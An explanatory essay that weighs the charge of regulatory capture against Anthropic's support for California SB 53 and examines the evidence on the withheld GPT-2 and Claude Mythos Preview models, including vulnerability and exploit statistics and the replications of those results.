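A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53 exempts any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. That reasoning applies to start-ups that buy Claude, but not to those that build rivals to it.

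### Bootleggers, Baptists and chief executives

In 1971 the economist George Stigler set out the theory behind Sacks's charge in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, arguing that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A government can keep out new competitors or hold back a substitute product, which no company can do by itself. A few companies will lobby hard for such a favour because each stands to gain a lot, while millions of customers will hardly notice the little they each lose. Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks competed with the railways. He found looser limits in states where farmers relied more on trucks.

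Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for federal regulators, explained in 1983 how rules of this kind win public support. His example was the ban on Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited from it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The bootleggers needed the Baptists because no politician could defend a law as a favour to bootleggers. Yandle's account holds even if the Baptists are sincere and don't know the bootleggers exist, and whether or not Sunday drinking does any harm.

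Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, applied Yandle's idea to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe AI may cause a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if the government protected a few approved AI companies from start-ups and from open-source software, which anyone may use and change. He thought the bootleggers usually get what they want, and pointed to the banking reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, after which the biggest banks grew even bigger.

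Andreessen's essay identifies people who might gain from regulation, but a possible gain is only a reason to examine the rules. If the rules result from regulatory capture, they should cost rivals more, in proportion to their size, than they cost the company that asked for them. This can happen even when the same rule applies to everyone. Suppose compliance costs every developer $2 million a year. A start-up with $50 million in annual revenue would spend 4 percent of it on compliance. A company with $7 billion, roughly Anthropic's annual rate when Amodei replied to Sacks, would spend 0.03 percent.

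### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

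The duties depend on two thresholds, which appear in the text of the law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The first is computing power. The law defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). The second is revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. This includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large company can't avoid the duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

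| Developer | Main duties | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has trained no model above 10²⁶ operations and plans none | None | None |
| Above 10²⁶ operations, revenue of $500 million or less | Publish basic facts about each new model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; make no misleading claims about catastrophic risk; protect whistleblowers | No fine under the disclosure rules, though employees can sue over retaliation |
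| Above 10²⁶ operations, revenue over $500 million | All of these, plus publish a safety framework and follow it; summarise risk assessments at each release; send the state regular summaries of risks from models in internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |

The computing threshold alone exempts almost every start-up. A common estimate of the computation in a training run is six times the number of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that impressed the industry in late 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or one-thirtieth of the threshold. If a good AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, renting the chips for a run that just reaches the threshold costs about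 $140 million.

A start-up that can pay for such a run but has little revenue falls into the middle row of the table. The duties in that row are light, but they make Amodei's statement that the law exempts every company below $500 million slightly too strong. A start-up that builds a product on Claude or ChatGPT has no duties under the law, which regulates the developers of models and not the businesses that use them (MultiState, 2025).

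The drafting history doesn't suggest an attempt to burden small companies either. In mid-2025 the bill had a computing threshold but no dollar threshold, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Legislators later added a revenue threshold of $100 million and then raised it to $500 million. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists other concessions to the bill's opponents. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic announced its support on 8 September, three days after the last amendments, so a cynic could say that it waited until the bill would cost it almost nothing.

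The bill's critics made the request that would have burdened small developers. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wrote in a letter that the law should "focus on model risk, not developer size". They cited DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, so under capture theory the letter deserves at least as much suspicion as Anthropic's. But the point about small developers may be right, and the experts Governor Newsom had commissioned to advise him also made it.

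Capture is more plausible among the large companies. In its letter of support, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, and that without the law companies might cut back on safety to compete. The law therefore places very little burden on a company that already publishes safety frameworks, and somewhat more on a rival that publishes less. Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar practices, so its advantage over its main competitors is probably small. The law may even work against Anthropic in one respect, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and a company that makes detailed promises runs a greater risk of this than one whose promises are vague.

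### What start-ups objected to in SB 1047

Start-ups had objected much more strongly to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, but they work differently.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Before release | Safeguards against critical harm; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Published disclosures |
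| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the computing cost of training, 30 percent for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the penalties under SB 1047 would have been $10 million and $30 million.

In June 2024 the start-up investor Y Combinator published a letter in which start-up founders objected to SB 1047. Few of them could have afforded to build a model that the bill covered, but they worried about how it would affect the models they built on. The founders argued that developers would become liable for what other people did with their models, and that the shutdown requirement would in effect ban open-source AI, since no company can switch off copies that other people have downloaded. If Meta stopped giving its models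 away, start-ups that relied on them would have to pay for a closed model, perhaps from Anthropic. Wiener narrowed the shutdown requirement that summer to copies under the developer's control, but many founders remained opposed.

SB 53 removes most of the grounds for these complaints. It has no shutdown duty, no power to prevent a release and no special liability for the misuse of a model. In vetoing SB 1047, Newsom feared that a bill aimed at the largest models would give the public false confidence, because smaller, more specialised models might be just as dangerous. His reasons for the veto had little to do with capture.

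Anthropic never wholeheartedly supported SB 1047. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei recalls having "mixed feelings" about it because rules written too early may miss the real dangers. He says Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy showed this problem, since requirements that mattered little could take up nearly all of the effort. SB 1047 would have hurt open-source competitors more than SB 53, so Anthropic's hesitation counts somewhat against the charge that it mainly wanted to hurt them. But this evidence is weak, because SB 1047 would also have exposed Anthropic to large penalties, and a calculating company might well accept a smaller advantage over competitors in exchange for lower costs.

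### Costs that the law does not name

SB 53 could harm small companies even though it exempts them. Under the law, a large developer that wants to release an open model has to explain publicly how it manages catastrophic risk. This is harder for an open model because users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't withdraw it after release. A cautious legal department might advise against the release, and small companies would then lose a free model. Evidence of this would be a developer citing the law as its reason for keeping a model closed, or a fall in large open releases that other causes don't explain.

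The trade groups also wanted the law to make clear that a developer has no duties for a model that unaffiliated people have substantially changed. The enacted text has no such clause. A company that modifies someone else's model seems fairly safe from the law's duties, because the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. The original developer's duties are less clear, and it may respond with stricter contracts for its customers.

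Each additional state law also adds costs. New York legislators passed the RAISE Act, a bill much like SB 53, in a form that gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, where California normally allows 15 days, and set fines of up to $30 million. A company with a large legal department can follow several sets of rules more easily than a new company can. This is the best argument for Sacks's complaint about the states, and Amodei accepts part of it, since he says he would prefer a single federal standard. But in 2025 Anthropic opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws because Congress was offering nothing in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

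The exemptions may not last. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and the preamble states that smaller companies' models may one day need "additional legislation". The department can only advise, so legislators would have to vote on any extension. The computing threshold is also fixed, so as chips improve over the next few years, more companies will be able to afford a training run that costs $140 million today.

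### From disclosure to a "DMV for AI"

By the summer of 2026, Amodei was asking for much more than disclosure. In his June essay, he argued that Claude Mythos's hacking abilities showed that the dangers had arrived. He proposed mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified outsiders, similar to the testing required for aircraft. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed.

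The quarrel resumed in August, when the investor Gavin Baker, citing people he trusted, claimed on a podcast co-hosted by Sacks that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, reports that Sacks called the supposed ambition "hubristic" and repeated the charge of regulatory capture.

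Amodei replied to Baker on X on 15 August. He wrote that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the frontier companies down "while *advantaging* smaller competitors", according to a copy archived by the newsletter The Code. He also argued that fair institutions can spread power out, as courts do when they protect people whom a mob would not. Sacks responded that a regulatory agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and are known for long queues. He predicted that models would wait for approval while China went ahead without such limits.

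Kahn mostly sided with Amodei, noting that restaurants face more rules than AI laboratories and that San Francisco still has over 3,000 restaurants. Kahn granted that large chains cope with the rules more easily than family businesses.

The restaurant comparison is imperfect because a food inspector can't usually keep every new restaurant closed until it passes a difficult scientific test. A regulator's power to block releases helps an established company more than a duty to publish does, since the company can keep selling its current model while a rival waits for permission. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies could afford the tests. It also quotes Amodei telling senators that open-source AI was heading down "a very dangerous path". Nobody can recall the copies of an open model, so a careful regulator who must be able to reverse a release would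 probably hold it to a higher standard.

How much this would hurt small companies depends on the details. In his essay, Amodei proposes testing only models above a computing threshold, which would spare most start-ups, but he doesn't mention a revenue exemption like the one in SB 53. A young laboratory with an expensive model and few customers would need such an exemption or a public subsidy for the tests. He also asks for safeguards against political favouritism, which would matter at least as much because companies that depend on an official's approval have a strong reason to seek that official's favour.

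The capture charge is therefore weak against SB 53 and stronger against the proposals of 2026. The newer proposals do not prove that the older law was a trick, since Amodei may have become more worried as the models improved. The generous exemption in SB 53 also does not show that a licensing system would burden newcomers as little.

### Money on both sides

In August 2025 Leading the Future, a fund that supports candidates opposed to strict AI regulation, announced more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In his June essay, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on testing and job losses.

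Federal lobbying is a smaller expense. For 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported about $3 million and Meta about $26 million, although Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI. State campaigns can also involve harsher tactics than lobbying. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI used legal threats to pressure supporters of SB 53.

Anthropic was alone among its peers in supporting SB 53, and the president of OpenAI helped fund the opposition. If strict rules reliably made money for large AI companies, one would expect more of them to fund efforts to pass such rules. This is evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole is seeking regulation for profit. A single company could still be doing so, and other companies have wanted rules that their competitors disliked.

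Nearly everyone in the dispute has something to gain. Sacks and Baker both come from the investment business. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that, by his own account, has invested in it. Just as Andreessen's "bootleggers" profit from regulation, some investors make more money when there are no rules, and they argue alongside people who sincerely believe in free markets and open software.

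### Telling capture from advocacy that also pays

Sincere advocacy and regulatory capture can produce the same speech and even the same bill, but they are more likely to differ over amendments. A company that mainly wants safety should accept exemptions for small rivals that pose little danger, and should keep supporting a rule when changes make it more expensive for the company to follow. A company that mainly wants an advantage should resist both the exemptions and the more expensive changes. Anthropic passes the exemption part of this test if its account of proposing one is accurate. It hasn't yet faced the harder part over SB 53, because the amendments made the bill cheaper to comply with. Drafts, emails and records of meetings with legislators would show what each company asked for in private.

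Another test is whether a company's position changes with its place in the market. Anthropic wanted disclosure when it was much smaller than OpenAI, and wants binding tests now that it is one of the leaders. Critics will find the timing convenient, while Amodei says the evidence of danger changed. His explanation would be more believable if Anthropic still wanted the tests after another company overtook it.

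If SB 53 is suppressing competition, fewer new companies should reach the frontier than one would expect from the cost of computing, and companies just below the revenue threshold should avoid growing past it. Both patterns would be hard to see soon because so few companies train models of this size.

In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, against the company's wishes. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* calls this a consequence of the company's own warnings, and quotes an official who thought Anthropic's leaders "politically naive". A company that had captured its regulator would presumably have avoided the restriction. But a company can try to capture a regulator and fail, so the episode is better evidence about Anthropic's influence than about its intentions.

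## GPT-2 and Claude Mythos: models withheld as too dangerous

A company can withhold a model it considers dangerous without a law requiring it to, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Critics called both decisions publicity. Calling a model too dangerous to release does imply that it is highly capable, and customers can't check this by trying the model. But outsiders have been able to check much more about Mythos than about GPT-2, because Anthropic's main claim was about flaws in software that other people maintain.

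### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 is a language model that continues any text a user gives it, and its paragraphs were unusually coherent for the time. According to Futurism, OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news articles and spam. VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model* adds that the company worried about automated deepfakes, fabricated material that passes for real. In February 2019, OpenAI therefore published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters compared with about 1.5 billion in the largest.

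OpenAI planned what it called a staged release, in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and study what people did with each before releasing the next. Its researchers reasoned that larger versions would be more useful to spammers because they wrote more reliably. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) announced that the full model would follow in a few months, unless misuse of the August version or a research partner's findings changed the plan.

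That August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own copy of the full-sized model before OpenAI had released it. They said it had taken about $50,000 worth of computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced a copy earlier that summer and then decided against publishing it. By then, people could get the model without OpenAI by downloading someone else's version or, with modest funds, training their own.

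OpenAI released the full model on 5 November. Synced (2019) lists the five observations in the company's closing post: people found GPT-2's text convincing, others could adapt the model for misuse, detecting its output was hard, researchers needed standards for studying bias, and OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far" (*GPT-2 1.5B release*). The company had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords), but no code, instructions or actual cases. It added that it could not know about every threat.

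Critics still cite GPT-2 because it looks like a false alarm that made its maker famous. Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had staged the release of one of its own models. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating them. His defence of the procedure is reasonable, but it also partly supports the criticism, since a company that wants to practise on a mild case should say clearly that it is doing so.

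The caution itself probably didn't prevent misuse, because anyone could download the Brown graduates' copy from August. But a few months is a short time to look for harm, and machine-written text is not labelled as such. OpenAI was right that people would flood others with easily generated text, but it was wrong to expect this from GPT-2, since the harm came later, with better models. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer tool curl, stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January 2026 because AI-generated ones were swamping his team.

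### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, because of its skill with software flaws. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use to crash it, steal data or take control of a machine. An exploit is a working method for doing so. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the program's developers don't yet know about. Developers fix a vulnerability by issuing a patch, which protects only the machines whose owners install it.

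On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos had found thousands of serious zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It said AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Its examples included a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Mythos had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. Developers had already patched the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws.

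*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account, says that the company did not train Mythos for this work and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working alone. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. Their success matters more for public safety than the age of any flaw, because a tool that only experts can use adds little to what experts already do.

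Anthropic gave 11 outside partners access to the model: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair their systems before similar models became common. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source groups. Once the free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

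Anthropic said it would offer models of this class to everyone once it could block their most dangerous answers, and in June it released one, Claude Fable 5. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access that block fewer answers.

### Bombs and bomb shelters

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" on the podcast Core Memory, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He compared the company to someone who announces that he has built a bomb and then offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). The comparison is a little unfair, because $100 million was the value of the credits Anthropic was giving away. But the credits also introduced some of the world's richest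 companies to a paid product.

Altman added that some people in technology use safety as a reason to keep AI under the control of a few, and promised that OpenAI would lean towards broad releases. OpenAI soon restricted access to a cybersecurity tool, which makes him an unconvincing critic of restricted access. This doesn't clear Anthropic of the charge of hype, since both companies might profit from a reputation for building powerful AI, but it does suggest that staff at two competing companies saw a risk in selling such tools to everybody.

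David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering six months earlier, made the same complaint about Mythos. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, thought the launch was overblown because Mythos was close to the trend set by earlier models. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who does not sell AI models, calls Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He says the press repeated Anthropic's claims until people believed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, which he considers untrue.

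Altman's point about a few hands deserves more attention than his joke. A small software company outside the programme had to wait, while several of the largest technology companies could search their own products and shared open-source code for flaws. Anthropic had a reason for choosing these large companies, since flaws in their systems would affect the most people. But a private company was deciding who could defend themselves first, and Anthropic itself wrote that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run the work.

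The launch clearly benefited Anthropic, but the company also gave up about two months of general sales of its best model. Neither fact shows whether Mythos could do what Anthropic said. Other people have since tested those claims in several ways.

### Finding a flaw in an excerpt and in a whole program

The quickest challenge came from AISLE, a company that sells a competing system for finding flaws. *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* reports that AISLE isolated the code relevant to the flaws Anthropic had described and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models detected a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. One used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens, less than a two-hundredth of the input price for Mythos. Another small model, which anyone may download, worked out the core of the OpenBSD flaw.

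This was an easier task than the one Mythos had performed. A large program may contain millions of lines, and a searcher does not know in advance which lines matter or whether there is a flaw at all. The flaw may also lie in how distant parts of the program interact, so whoever selects the relevant code has already done some of the analysis. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* acknowledges this, describing the experiment as a narrower test than an independent search of a whole codebase.

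With the excerpt, AISLE's models in effect started from Anthropic's successful run and avoided the cost of the search. To search a program, Anthropic ran many copies of Mythos, told each to concentrate on a different file, and began with the files most likely to contain a flaw. Another copy then checked the reports and discarded trivial ones. Carlini and colleagues write that a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

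False alarms are the other difficulty. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* counted 18 correct detections in 18 trials with flawed code, but also 12 false alarms in 18 trials without a flaw. Suppose only one of a program's 1,000 excerpts has a flaw. A model with those error rates would flag that excerpt and about 666 sound ones, and somebody would have to check them all to find the real flaw. Even a false alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about ten false reports for each true one. Eighteen trials are too few to measure an error rate precisely, but the example shows why a perfect score on flawed excerpts means little without a low false alarm rate.

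AISLE then tried the harder task of searching an entire codebase with small models, using a program described in *System Over Model*. The program found the FreeBSD flaw again in repeated tests, and it also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. The new bugs are better evidence, because a tester who already knows about a flaw can recognise the right report among hundreds of wrong ones. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that AISLE did not claim in this follow-up to have found the OpenBSD flaw again. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, a separate replication also suggested that public models can find much of what Mythos found.

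So the impression that only Mythos could find such flaws was wrong. Anthropic encouraged it by opening its announcement with the discoveries, although it had written a month earlier that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Schneier's claim that Mythos is no better than other models also goes beyond the evidence. To settle the matter, someone would have to let several models search the same unfamiliar programs with the same budget, then count the real flaws and false alarms.

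### Turning flaws into exploits

Anthropic says its main worry was what Mythos could do with a flaw after finding it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, describe its ability to build complete exploits as a "step-change" and a primary reason for the limited release. Anthropic's April account had already distinguished between finding flaws and exploiting them, so this was not a new argument, although the paper was written in May, after the replications.

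AISLE's experiment does not bear on this claim, because AISLE asked small models to reason about how someone might exploit a flaw without having to produce a working exploit. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* compares this to describing a lockpick instead of making one and trying it in the lock.

The most widely quoted result comes from a test in which Anthropic had its models try to exploit flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had already patched these flaws in the next version. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times, a success rate of 72 percent, which implies about 250 attempts.

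When Anthropic removed two of the known flaws from the test, the rate fell to 4.4 percent, or about 11 successes in 250 attempts. Nearly all of the 181 exploits had therefore relied on the same two flaws. Adaptive Security's *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mythos fully exploited four distinct flaws, whereas Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably. That is a real improvement, but it sounds much less alarming than a rise from two exploits to 181.

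How much this weakens the warning depends on the threat being considered. An attacker needs only one working flaw, so a model that can pick the two best from fifty crash reports and exploit them reliably is dangerous even if it fails with the rest. But the test supplied the flaws and covered only one component, and a complete browser has further defences. Readers who took the number as the chance that Mythos could break into an up-to-date browser were mistaken.

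Another internal test used about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Anthropic graded the worst failure each model could cause on a scale from 1, an ordinary crash, to 5, full control of the program. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs. This is better evidence of a large improvement because the flaws weren't supplied in advance, though outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own account of the result.

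### The British test and the trend

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provided the most useful outside check. It built a simulated company network and had Mythos attempt a 32-step attack on it. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs in April, and a later version did so in 6 of 10 in May.

The institute doesn't sell AI models, and it measured sustained work rather than a single discovery. But with only ten runs, a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. If the April and May versions were equally capable, their results would still differ by three or more runs up to a quarter of the time by chance. The test supports the claim that Mythos could sometimes carry out a long attack by itself, but it is weak evidence that the model's ability doubled in a month. The test also used a simulated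 network, so it doesn't show how the model would fare against a company whose staff are watching for intruders and can shut them out.

Even if Mythos was close to the existing trend, as Marcus objected, small improvements at each step can greatly raise a model's chance of finishing a long task. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and independent, and that the model must get each one right the first time. If *p* is the chance of success at one step, the chance of finishing is *p*³². A model that succeeds at 90 percent of steps would finish only about 3 percent of the time. At 96.3 percent per step it would finish 30 percent of the time, and at 98.4 percent it would finish 60 percent of the time. Real attacks allow second attempts, so these figures are not estimates of Mythos's ability, but they show how a model can improve gradually and still become able to do something that its predecessors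 almost never did.

Marcus may therefore be right about the trend even if the danger was not exaggerated. His point counts against calling the model as a whole a "leap" or a "step-change". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos scored 83.1 percent on CyberGym, a test of work with real software vulnerabilities, against 66.6 for Opus 4.6. That is a clear gain but hardly a break from earlier progress. The improvement in exploit-building was sharper, at least by Anthropic's measurements. If Mythos was on the trend, other companies would soon have similar models, which was Anthropic's stated reason for hurrying to help defenders.

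### What became of the thousands of flaws

Anthropic projected its figure of "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities from a small sample. When it announced the figure, human reviewers had checked 198 reports. Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases, and the company extrapolated to the rest. Over 99 percent of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic could say little about them.

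Since May, Anthropic has published running totals of flaws in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws that developers have patched | 97 | 629 |
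| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |

By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 6,009 valid, or 94.2 percent. The claim of thousands has therefore held up, with some qualifications. The totals cover every Claude model, not only Mythos, and Anthropic pays the firms. A flaw counts as valid even if someone else had reported it first or the developers see no need to fix it. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of its reports to developers without an independent check. The 94.2 percent rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because reviewers concentrate on the ones that look most serious.

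The severity ratings were more clearly inflated. About five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Among the findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Maintainers may play down mistakes in their own programs, but they also know whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, which a model or a hired reviewer may miss. Reviewers had confirmed 62.4 percent of the findings they examined as high or critical by Anthropic's own update in May, according to an article reposted on longform.social.

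Garrity also thinks that more of the findings are false than Anthropic admits. When he looked, the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws and 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. Stenberg had described a similar result with curl, where five reports from Mythos included one real vulnerability, one harmless bug and three false alarms. Some of the withdrawn findings may have been real flaws that someone else had already fixed. Garrity found 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic told them. His stronger evidence is that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, more than twice as many as the ledger. That looks like careless bookkeeping, a serious fault in a company that asks people to trust its numbers.

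The public catalogue of vulnerabilities, known as CVE, provides another check. Soon after the launch, VulnCheck found only 40 entries that credited Anthropic's researchers, and one that mentioned Glasswing. By 9 November, 442 entries credited the company, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*. That was about 0.5 percent of the year's entries. Many flaws never receive an entry, and partners can fix their own software without mentioning Mythos, so this count is a minimum.

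The slow repairs cast doubt on the plan behind the limited release. Anthropic withheld Mythos to give defenders time, but by late May, a few weeks before the public could use a model of the same class, open-source developers had patched only 97 of the flaws it had reported to them. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The partners may have done better with their own products. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* says they found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month, and that Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs. No public list exists for checking these figures.

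### Whether attacks increased

Anthropic warned in April that AI could make cyberattacks "much more frequent and destructive". By November, the number of published flaws had roughly doubled, while the number attackers had used had risen more slowly.

| Count | All of 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published flaws, from the tracking site CVE.ICU | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November |
| Exploited flaws confirmed by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 245 | 283 by autumn |
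| Exploited flaws counted by Google | 127 | 141 by the end of August |

The figures for published flaws come from Cornelißen, and those from CISA come from NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). The Google count, from Greig (2026) in *Google*, covers 141 flaws over eight months, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher than in 2025. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Cisco Talos compared equal periods and found published flaws up 105 percent and additions to CISA's list up 37 percent. Cisco is one of Anthropic's launch partners, and the Talos post recommends Cisco products, but the comparison relies on public lists.

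VulnCheck keeps a broader catalogue of exploited flaws and added 1,363 of them in 2026. It finds that attackers use a steady 1.4 percent of published flaws, but because the total has doubled, that share still means roughly twice as many exploited flaws. Attackers are also getting faster. According to Clubic, VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

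It is less clear why the numbers rose. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase in published flaws to AI, though VulnCheck could find only 1,061 flaws in the first half of the year whose credits mention AI. Google's researchers attribute the rise in attacks more to faster use of flaws that developers had already made public than to a surge in new zero-days. They think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements and work out what the patches fixed. If so, the increase in discoveries also helps attackers, because they can learn from each patch about a flaw that remains on every machine that hasn't installed it. Anthropic accounts for a small share of those discoveries.

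None of these reports shows that anyone attacked a company with Mythos. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quoted a VulnCheck researcher who thought AI was so far helping people who search for flaws more than people who exploit them. NDTV concluded in the autumn that the flood of flaws had "not become a wave of attacks", although evidence of an attack often appears months later. Anthropic was right about the direction of change, but the severe damage it said could follow had not appeared by mid-November.

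### What Anthropic has to be trusted on

Carlini and colleagues admit that keeping unpatched flaws secret makes some of their claims "difficult to verify". Anthropic therefore publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document, for many of its findings. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the code, but anyone who later receives the document can repeat the calculation and check whether the codes match. For the hashes in its April post, Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

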